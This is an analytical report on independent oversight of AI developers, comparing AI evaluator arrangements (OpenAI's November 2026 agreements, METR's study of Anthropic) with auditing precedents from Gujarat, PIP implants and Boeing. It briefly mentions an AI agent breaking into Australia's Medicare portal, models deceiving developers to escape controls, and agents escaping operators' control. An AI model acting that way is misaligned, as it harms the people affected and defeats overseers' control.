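Like most rules written in anticipation of harm, the RAISE Act may miss some incidents. The text published by the New York State Senate counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Other incidents count if the harm is catastrophic, or if a model deceives its developer to escape its controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal injured nobody, so a similar break-in might not count under New York's law, depending on whether the agent had also deceived its developer.

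The White House accord deals with some of the same matters for the six companies, but has no penalty. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety. They also said they would aim for an independent committee of each board to meet by 31 January 2027 and review compliance, so a company could miss that date without breaking its promise.

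In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, argues that the accord has a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is a good one. California will at least register its auditors and require them to be independent. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, and no law enforces that auditor's independence.

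### What government testers can see and do

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart are their countries' nearest equivalents to public inspectors, but neither can rely on a legal right to see a company's models. The British institute has voluntary agreements with the main developers. It receives models before release, studies what they can do and tests their safeguards, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. It can warn a developer about a problem, but the agreements don't let it stop a release.

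This access is fragile. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to the British institute first. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had access to the model, but that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

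Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had reversed its request by 12 October. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When asked how long this would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

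A British law might not have prevented this. Parliament could make pre-release testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer could then sell it elsewhere first, and the US government could still object to sharing the model. The power to compel access is most useful to a government that has the company on its territory or controls a market the company needs, which favours the United States and the EU over Britain.

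The United States is home to the AI companies but has given its testers little support. The Commerce Department's testing centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. According to the Associated Press report in HeadTopics, its director was hired and fired within days in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

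Some people think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings to please the industry. The evidence for the new reporting arrangement comes from anonymous sources, but nobody disputes that the reports have stopped. This seriously weakens the argument that public inspectors answer to voters, because voters can't judge inspectors whose findings they don't see.

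In October, CAISSI and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' control. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that one of the practices involves using independent external auditors. So even the government's own testing centre seems to expect private reviewers to do part of the work.

### What happened when New York City required audits

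New York City requires audits of a much simpler kind of AI, software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer picks the auditor, but must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it is using the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

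The audit is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a tool recommends 40 out of 100 male applicants and 24 out of 100 female applicants. The auditor divides the women's selection rate (24%) by the men's (40%) and reports an impact ratio of 0.6. The auditor makes similar comparisons for race and ethnicity, but the law doesn't require any for age or disability. It also doesn't oblige the employer to stop using a tool with a poor ratio, although other laws against discrimination still apply. A published audit can therefore reassure applicants who don't realise how little the law requires.

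For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for bias audits of hiring software and notices to job candidates. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices from 13.

The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such software. Others may have decided that the law didn't apply to theirs. Under the city's rules, it covers a tool only if its output counts for more than any other factor in a decision or can overrule a human's conclusion. An employer could say that its recruiters gave more weight to interviews, and nobody outside the company could easily check. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one ignoring the law.

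The city could have investigated, but it relied mainly on complaints. According to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforced the law, had received only two complaints about hiring tools in about two years. That is weak evidence that employers were complying, because rejected applicants are unlikely to know that software was involved. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline about such tools, operators misdirected 75% of the calls.

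The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of these might not be confirmed by a full investigation, but the difference is large enough to be a concern.

Supporters of public inspection can fairly say that Local Law 144 left too much to employers, who decided whether the law applied to them and hired their own auditors. The RAISE Act avoids part of this problem, since a state can check computing power and revenue more easily than how much weight a recruiter gave to a score. But under Local Law 144, it was a public authority that missed most of the likely violations, and it took a second public body to discover this. State enforcement is not enough if the responsible agency mostly waits for complaints and doesn't know what to look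 for.

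## Whether reviewers stay independent of the companies they review

New York City's hiring law let employers choose and pay their own auditors, which gave the auditors a reason to be lenient. Leniency is hard to prove because a lenient report on a bad product looks like an honest report on a good one. To tell them apart, someone independent of the company has to recheck the product. Researchers have done this for factory pollution and found leniency among auditors whom the companies chose and paid.

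A company can have power over its reviewers by paying them, selecting them, deciding what they can see, or controlling what they publish. Addressing one of these often does nothing about the others. For example, an evaluator who refuses a company's money still can't examine a model the company keeps hidden.

### When honest reporting pays

Suppose an auditor has found a serious fault and is deciding whether to leave it out of the report. A truthful report may cost the auditor the client. A false one may lead to a fine, a lost licence or a ruined reputation, but only if somebody finds out. For an auditor who cares only about money, honest reporting pays when

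p × L > q × F

where

- p is the chance that somebody exposes a false report;
- L is what the auditor then loses;
- q is how much a truthful report raises the chance of losing the client;
- F is the profit the auditor expects from that client in future.

In a hypothetical case, an auditor finds a fault at a client from which it expects $2 million in future profit. Reporting the fault would raise the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, for an expected cost of $800,000. Leaving it out carries a 5% chance of exposure, which would cost the auditor $10 million, so the expected penalty is $500,000. The auditor can therefore expect to be $300,000 better off by leaving the fault out.

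A regulator could change this by checking more reports. If the chance of exposure rose to 10%, the expected penalty would be $1 million and honesty would be more profitable. Or the regulator could assign auditors to companies, so that a client couldn't drop an auditor over a bad report. Then q would be zero, and even a 5% chance of exposure would be enough, unless the company offered a bribe.

The formula also applies to unpaid reviewers if F includes anything else they hope to get from the company. For a research nonprofit, that may be access to the next model.

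### The Gujarat pollution experiment

The best test of paid auditors is a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, certain highly polluting plants had been required to submit a yearly audit by a private firm they hired and paid. The auditors visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent their report to the plant and the Board. On paper, the scheme had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI auditors. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for an inaccurate report.

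But nobody trusted the reports. Plants that disclosed what they paid for an audit reported an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At the average price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random and changed the rules for those plants in four ways:

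1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool of money, rather than the plant, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, second measurements of the same pollutants at the same places, on a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
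4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that they might. For particulate matter, fine particles that are harmful to breathe, auditors under the old rules reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but 59% of the back-checks were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Auditors seem to have invented figures that met the limit but weren't suspiciously low.

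Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed that a plant complied. The new rules cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some false reporting remained for particulate matter, where 39% of the auditors' readings were still in the suspicious band just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

The new scheme's effect does not seem to come simply from attracting more honest firms. Several firms worked under both sets of rules at once (15 of the 34 in the second year), and the same firm reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. Much of the bias went away when honest reporting paid better, which also counts against a pessimistic idea from psychology that auditors who are deeply involved with their clients cannot be impartial.

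A survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution at plants under the new rules was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest improvement. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, which fits the Board's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the study, the Board had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants at least once. If it had never punished anyone, truthful audits might have changed very little.

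The experiment can't show which of the four changes produced the effect, because every plant in the new scheme got all of them. In terms of the inequality, random assignment reduced the fees an auditor could lose by being honest, back-checks raised the chance of exposure, and the accuracy bonus made a false report more expensive. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that the bonus helped on its own.

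They also argue that each part of the scheme depends on the others. A plant can undermine higher official pay by secretly paying its auditor, unless someone checks the auditor's work. Back-checks are a weak deterrent if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency continues to bring in business. An assigned auditor may still make up measurements if the fee doesn't cover taking them. A government that copied only the cheapest part of the scheme could therefore get much less than an 80% improvement.

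The authors warn that the findings may not apply to other industries, and there are two particular reasons for caution with AI. First, pollution has a legal limit, and any trained person can repeat the measurement a week later with a standard instrument, whereas two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Second, and more importantly, plants in Gujarat had much less power over access and publication than AI companies have. The law required the audit, and the report went to the regulator with or without the plant's agreement. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence about payment and selection, but little about what happens when a company can also refuse access or redact the findings.

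### The certifier that PIP chose

The case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant manufacturer, shows how a certifier can fail without fabricating anything. Under European law, the manufacturer needed approval from a notified body, a private organisation that a national government has authorised to certify medical devices. The manufacturer could choose the body and paid for its work. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification company.

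PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. TÜV visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and gave notice every time. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told French police that he had ordered employees to hide the evidence before these visits. TÜV did not examine the company's business records or have the implants inspected. From the purchase records, it might have learned that PIP was buying too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold.

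French regulators inspected the factory in 2010 after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, and they discovered the fraud. By then, around 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013.

The TÜV case suggests that a certifier in a competitive market has little reason to look harder than the rules require. Surprise visits and laboratory tests cost money and annoy clients, who can go to a less demanding certifier next time. A certifier that never looks can also truthfully say it didn't know, a defence that a certifier who lies doesn't have. Nobody has shown that TÜV knew about the silicone, so the case doesn't prove that the manufacturer's fees bought a false certificate.

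The law partly supported that defence. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. French courts disagreed for years about TÜV's liability, until a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that it had been negligent.

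The EU responded mainly by changing certifiers' access to manufacturers. Its 2017 regulation on medical devices requires the certifiers, called notified bodies, to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples, but manufacturers still choose and pay them. The reform in Gujarat changed how auditors were chosen and paid, but auditors still made their visits by appointment. Each reform addressed only the kind of dependence that had done the most damage.

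### Who pays AI reviewers

The simplest way to fund an AI review is for the company under review to pay, as Anthropic will pay Accenture. The company benefits from a good review and can easily afford it. But the same arrangement failed in Gujarat, and Accenture has more to lose than its review fee because it does other business with Anthropic.

Investors or customers could pay instead. Credit ratings, which tell investors how likely a borrower is to repay, provide some evidence that who pays can affect the result. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the borrowers it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers plausibly had more business at stake. Investors in AI companies would also want accurate information, but they may care more about the share price than about harm to other people. They may also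 be able to learn the result of a review that another investor paid for, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

A common pool would avoid this problem. Each developer could pay a fixed levy, perhaps based on its revenue or computing power, and a public body or an independent nonprofit would hire the reviewers. A company couldn't stop paying because it disliked a report. The pool would need to be large enough to pay for thorough work, or reviews would be underpriced, as audits were in Gujarat. Whoever ran the pool could also favour friendly reviewers, which is why Gujarat's random assignment mattered as well as its central fund.

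METR takes no payment for its assessments and relies on donations. According to METR's *Featured Research*, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have also given it free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and sell the use of their models. METR could in principle raise donations to buy tokens, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses. It therefore still depends on developers mainly for access and publication.

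| Arrangement | Who pays | Who selects | Who controls access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary audits | The plant | The plant | The law requires the audit, but the auditor visits by appointment | The auditor reports to the plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat, experimental audits | A central pool | Researchers, at random | As above, with unannounced back-checks | As above |
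| PIP's certification | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The certifier gave notice of its visits | The certifier issued the certificate |
| METR's study of Anthropic | Donors, with free tokens from Anthropic | Anthropic invited METR | Anthropic | METR, after Anthropic's redactions |

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI's agreements with four outside organisations, signed on 16 November, show how much a company can control reviewers through the access it grants. In September, Sam Altman had pledged that evaluators would have "employee-like access". But the agreements give each organisation a much narrower job, according to the terms quoted by the blogger Zvi and in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

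| Organisation | What it will examine | Limits on access | What the public should see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; only employees whom OpenAI has approved, unless it is told first | Two reports, after any redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | One training run; a broader study of monitoring still needs agreement | Findings, after any redactions |
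| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models and documents | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI has not defined in detail | Some lessons; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

The work looks useful. METR can set its own priorities within the training run, and will see intermediate versions of the model and records of what OpenAI's monitoring caught. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the work is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October. Zvi also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which many people would consider an embedded evaluator's main job.

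Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees use Slack to find out what their colleagues are worried about, while evaluators without access have to know what to ask and whom to ask.

The rule about interviews may matter more. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who suspected that managers were hiding a fault would probably have to let OpenAI know she wanted to talk to Apollo, and after the dismissals in October she might well decide against it.

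Apollo has some protection when it publishes. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This could stop Apollo from publishing gossip, but also a true account that only an employee could give. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can tell readers that it refused. That is better than METR's earlier pilot, in which a company could leave without anyone knowing.

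The possibility of being bought by an AI company could influence a reviewer far more than an ordinary fee. Zvi cites a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. But Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could do more good independently, so the episode can also be read in its favour.

OpenAI's defence is that nobody has yet set a standard for embedded evaluations. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns. OpenAI also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the evaluators would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models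 its researchers use.

A careful pilot is a reasonable way to begin, particularly since evaluators can leak secrets, but it isn't what Altman promised. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knew the subject well, though he was in a dispute with the company. His former colleague Mikita Balesni recalled that evaluators were still negotiating small improvements to their access in the week he left. An evaluator who has to bargain for each document may hesitate to publish something that makes the next negotiation harder.

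The four organisations also work under different terms, which makes their reports hard to compare. Mother Jones objects that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI dictate those terms. Standard terms set by an outside body would help, because they would prevent OpenAI from giving the most access to the organisation it expected to be least critical. There is no evidence that OpenAI did so this time.

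### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic is a better test of what a reviewer can do with deep access and no payment. In the study, published on 5 November 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study was separate from the long-term access that Anthropic gave six METR employees in October.

METR's project ran from 12 August to 29 October. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. Anthropic also gave METR test scores for unreleased models and data on training, computing power, headcount and its staff's use of AI.

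METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate it had achieved between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It compared the new rate with that whole earlier period, though some press accounts said development was twice as fast as a year before.

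The main measurement behind this judgement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's report that, by that index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

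METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and faster individuals don't make the whole company equally faster.

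This looks like independent work so far, but Anthropic's right to redact any non-public information let it remove most of the key evidence from the published version. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and say that these depended on redacted material. It also included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

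METR saw no sign of a major obstacle that would stop Anthropic's models from improving over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and had little confidence in this conclusion. Zvi reports on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles, so other experts can't check the reasoning that would most benefit from a second opinion.

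Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive, and that helping other developers go faster would worsen the risks METR worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice, but called it a trade-off and said the company was still weighing the trade-off.

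This argument is plausible. If a particular research technique doubles the speed of AI progress, publishing it could be dangerous. But publishing it would also cost Anthropic money, so the company has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to make the same redactions. In doubtful cases, an outsider can't tell which reason was decisive.

The redactions make bias harder to detect, in METR as well as in Anthropic, though they don't show that METR's conclusions were biased. In the inequality, they lower the chance that somebody exposes a false or careless report. METR has a good reputation to lose, but a less scrupulous reviewer with the same terms could make mistakes that nobody outside would find.

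METR's willingness to publish is some evidence that it remained independent, as is the statement in its companion review that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration. But the headline finding was not clearly bad for Anthropic. Its chief executive was already calling for a slowdown because progress was so fast, and the company was preparing to sell shares to investors, some of whom may like to hear that its models are improving twice as quickly. Publishing a finding that Anthropic had lied about a dangerous model would have been a harder test of METR's independence.

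METR's publication terms have varied a good deal. METR reports that some earlier arrangements required it to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval. A company with approval rights can block a whole report, while one with only redaction rights can remove parts of it. For Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR (2025) judged the redactions and found them justified on balance and accurately marked. This helps readers, who can't see the missing text, but it would help more if somebody other than the invited reviewer made the judgement, since METR may want Anthropic to invite it again.

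### A trial of assigned auditors

Nobody has yet tested whether AI companies get more lenient reviews when they choose and pay their reviewers. There are too few frontier developers for an experiment like Gujarat's, but a regulator could run one with companies that sell hiring software or companion chatbots. There are many more of these companies, and the law already requires some of them to be audited.

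It could divide the companies at random into four groups. One group would choose and pay their auditors, as companies do now, and another would choose auditors who are paid from a common pool. The other two groups would get randomly assigned auditors, paid by the company in one group and from the pool in the other. This would separate the effects of selection and payment, which the Gujarat experiment could not do. All the auditors would receive the same fee, so that those in one group couldn't afford to do more work than those in another.

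A second team with the same access would then repeat the audits without seeing the first results. This would be harder than measuring pollution again, because the second team could also be wrong. The regulator could reduce this problem by having known faults planted in some of the systems. For example, a company could give both teams a test version of its hiring software that marked down applicants from certain postcodes, without telling them it was faulty. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal in which whoever hires an inspector randomly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it.

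The trial wouldn't have to be enormous if the bias were large. Suppose, again with invented figures, that auditors fail to report a planted fault in 30% of audits when the company selects them and in 10% when it doesn't. With about 125 audits, half of them by assigned auditors, researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the true difference were only a few percentage points, they would need many more audits, but it would also matter less who selected the auditors.

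A regulator would have to take part in a trial from the beginning. In Gujarat, the Board approved the changes under study and had staff on the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. Without a public authority's backing, a trial would include only companies willing to accept an auditor they hadn't chosen, and those companies probably have the least to hide.

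A trial with hiring software still wouldn't prove much about frontier developers, because far fewer specialists can audit them. It also wouldn't test Anthropic's redactions. To test those, an outsider with no stake in METR or Anthropic could read the full November study under a confidentiality agreement and mark what would help a competitor or an attacker. If the outsider would have published most of what Anthropic removed, the company's commercial interests probably influenced the redactions. If the outsider's redactions nearly matched Anthropic's, the public would have a better reason to accept the secrecy, although it still couldn't check METR's conclusions.

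## How much checking a regulator can hand over, as tested in aviation

Aviation regulators have gone further than letting a company choose its auditor. They let the manufacturer's own engineers certify parts of its aircraft on the regulator's behalf, an arrangement called delegated certification. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has done this for more than 50 years, and most other countries' authorities do it too. Flying became very safe in that time, but delegation also played a part in the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

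### How delegated certification works

An American airliner needs two kinds of approval. A type certificate approves the design, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to fly. In both cases the manufacturer has to show that it has met the FAA's standards. The FAA is legally responsible for deciding whether it has, but Congress allows the agency to delegate much of the work to qualified people outside it.

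At Boeing, the FAA's delegates are employees paid by the company, but they are supposed to act for the FAA when they examine a test result or a safety analysis. The FAA writes the standards, chooses which tasks to delegate, reviews its delegates' work and issues the type certificate.

The FAA delegates because it has too few specialists to check everything, and because a manufacturer's engineers know their product better than an inspector can. Under a program set up in 2005, the agency was supposed to hand over low-risk, well-understood designs so its staff could focus on anything new or critical to safety, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

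That figure would be less alarming if the remaining 6% contained all the risky tasks. Delegation works only if the regulator correctly identifies which tasks are risky, and a regulator without enough experts may have to rely on the manufacturer for that.

The delegates' position also weakened. They used to deal directly with the FAA, but under the newer system they report through Boeing managers, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*.

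### How the 737 MAX passed

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots.

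In the original design, MCAS acted only at high speed, in conditions rare on passenger flights, and could move the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing let MCAS act at low speed too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software could also act repeatedly, and it relied on a single sensor. Boeing had been more cautious with an earlier version for a military tanker, which used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the stick.

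The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reconstructed what Boeing knew and what reached the FAA.

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot takes more than ten seconds to react to an unwanted activation and finds the result "catastrophic" | Boeing doesn't share the result, and no rule requires it to |
| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function; a delegate agrees | MCAS does not become an area of emphasis |
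| December 2015 | A delegate asks whether one faulty sensor could mislead MCAS | The concern doesn't reach the agency |
| 30 March 2016 | Managers approve the more powerful version; about three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asks to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | An official who doesn't know about the redesign agrees |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Boeing revises its safety analyses | The FAA delegates the final approval of two analyses to Boeing |
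| March 2017 | | The FAA certifies the aircraft |

Boeing's staff recorded why they planned in 2013 to describe MCAS as an extension of Speed Trim. They feared that presenting it as new could bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which airlines would have had to pay for. The committee accepts that the description was technically accurate. But it made a function that no commercial aircraft had used before easier to overlook, and the delegate who was supposed to protect the FAA's interests approved the description.

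At first the FAA sorted some of the tasks correctly. In 2015 it kept for itself the safety analysis of the part of the tail that MCAS moved. But in December 2016 it accepted Boeing's submission and delegated the approval. A month later it rejected a version of the flight-control analysis because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. Overall, it had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

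Boeing says it told the FAA about the expanded version many times, and that FAA staff saw it working during test flights. But the inspector general found that Boeing didn't submit certification documents detailing the changes, including the much greater power to lower the nose, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Both accounts could be true, since an official can watch a system on a test flight without learning that the safety analysis describes an older version.

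In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, and the pilots lost control. A faulty sensor and MCAS also brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 the following March.

### What the inquiries concluded

The FAA invited nine foreign aviation authorities and NASA to join the Joint Authorities Technical Review of the MAX's flight controls. The reviewers reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing's documents never presented MCAS for evaluation as one complete function. Different groups at the FAA received pieces of the information, and none of them understood the whole system. The FAA had written or received 88 "issue papers" on particular features of the aircraft, but none on MCAS. The reviewers thought that if the FAA had been fully aware of the details of MCAS, it would probably have required an issue paper, which would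 probably have identified the danger.

Even so, the reviewers concluded that, with adequate engagement by the FAA, the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety". Most of them came from authorities that probably delegate too, so they may have been inclined to defend the practice. But they criticised how the agency had used delegation. The FAA's office at Boeing had to certify aircraft and supervise the delegates at the same time, with too few specialists, some of whom had limited experience of key technical matters. The office had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation.

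The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, who had received about 600,000 pages of records, reached a harsher conclusion. They found that the FAA had delegated too much and that Boeing's delegates couldn't act independently of the company. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates reported "undue pressure". The Senate Commerce Committee later heard from an engineer who had to prepare engines to pass FAA tests and also test them on the FAA's behalf.

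The two inquiries disagree less than they seem to. The international reviewers said that extensive delegation can be safe if the regulator understands what it is delegating, and the congressional staff showed that the FAA lacked that understanding in the case of MCAS.

More FAA experts might have helped, but only if their managers listened to them. The House committee found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including one about the MAX's rudder cables. Running tests itself did not guarantee the FAA's independence either. A separate Senate Commerce Committee investigation concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the agency's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure while the agency was deciding whether to let the grounded MAX fly again.

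The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, which is troubling for any rule-based system. The international reviewers explained that a compliant aircraft could still be dangerous because rules are less likely to cover every situation as systems become more complex and interact in unforeseen ways. Boeing could keep its test pilot's slow reaction to itself because no rule required it to report such results.

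### How Boeing lost and regained its authority

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021) urged the FAA to carry it out without delay. The law gives the FAA a say in who may serve as a delegate, forbids companies to interfere with delegates and lets delegates contact the FAA directly. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it can delegate findings about a critical design feature. If a similar law had been in force ten years earlier and Boeing had obeyed it, the FAA would have learned much of what Boeing kept from it about MCAS.

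The law also required an outside panel to examine safety culture at companies with delegated authority. The panel's report on Boeing, published in February 2024, contained 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel found that senior managers and other employees saw the company's safety culture differently. Boeing had reorganised its delegates to protect them from interference, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs. A company can therefore comply with a ban on interference while its delegates are still afraid to raise concerns.

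A month before the report came out, a panel covering an unused door opening had blown out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Investigators found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. The FAA had taken over issuing the MAX's airworthiness certificates from Boeing's delegates in 2019, so its own inspector gave this aircraft final approval and missed the fault, which was hidden behind the cabin wall. This is good evidence that a regulator can't make an aircraft safe simply by taking back final approval.

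The FAA responded by capping production at 38 MAX jets a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*. In October 2025 the agency let Boeing build more, but FAA inspectors continued to oversee production as before, Fortune (2025) reported.

From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks, which allowed their checks to be compared (FAA 2025). If Boeing's delegates were more lenient, they should have found fewer faults in their weeks than the FAA found in its own. After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported "comparable production quality findings" from both, and from 20 July 2026 it let Boeing issue the certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft.

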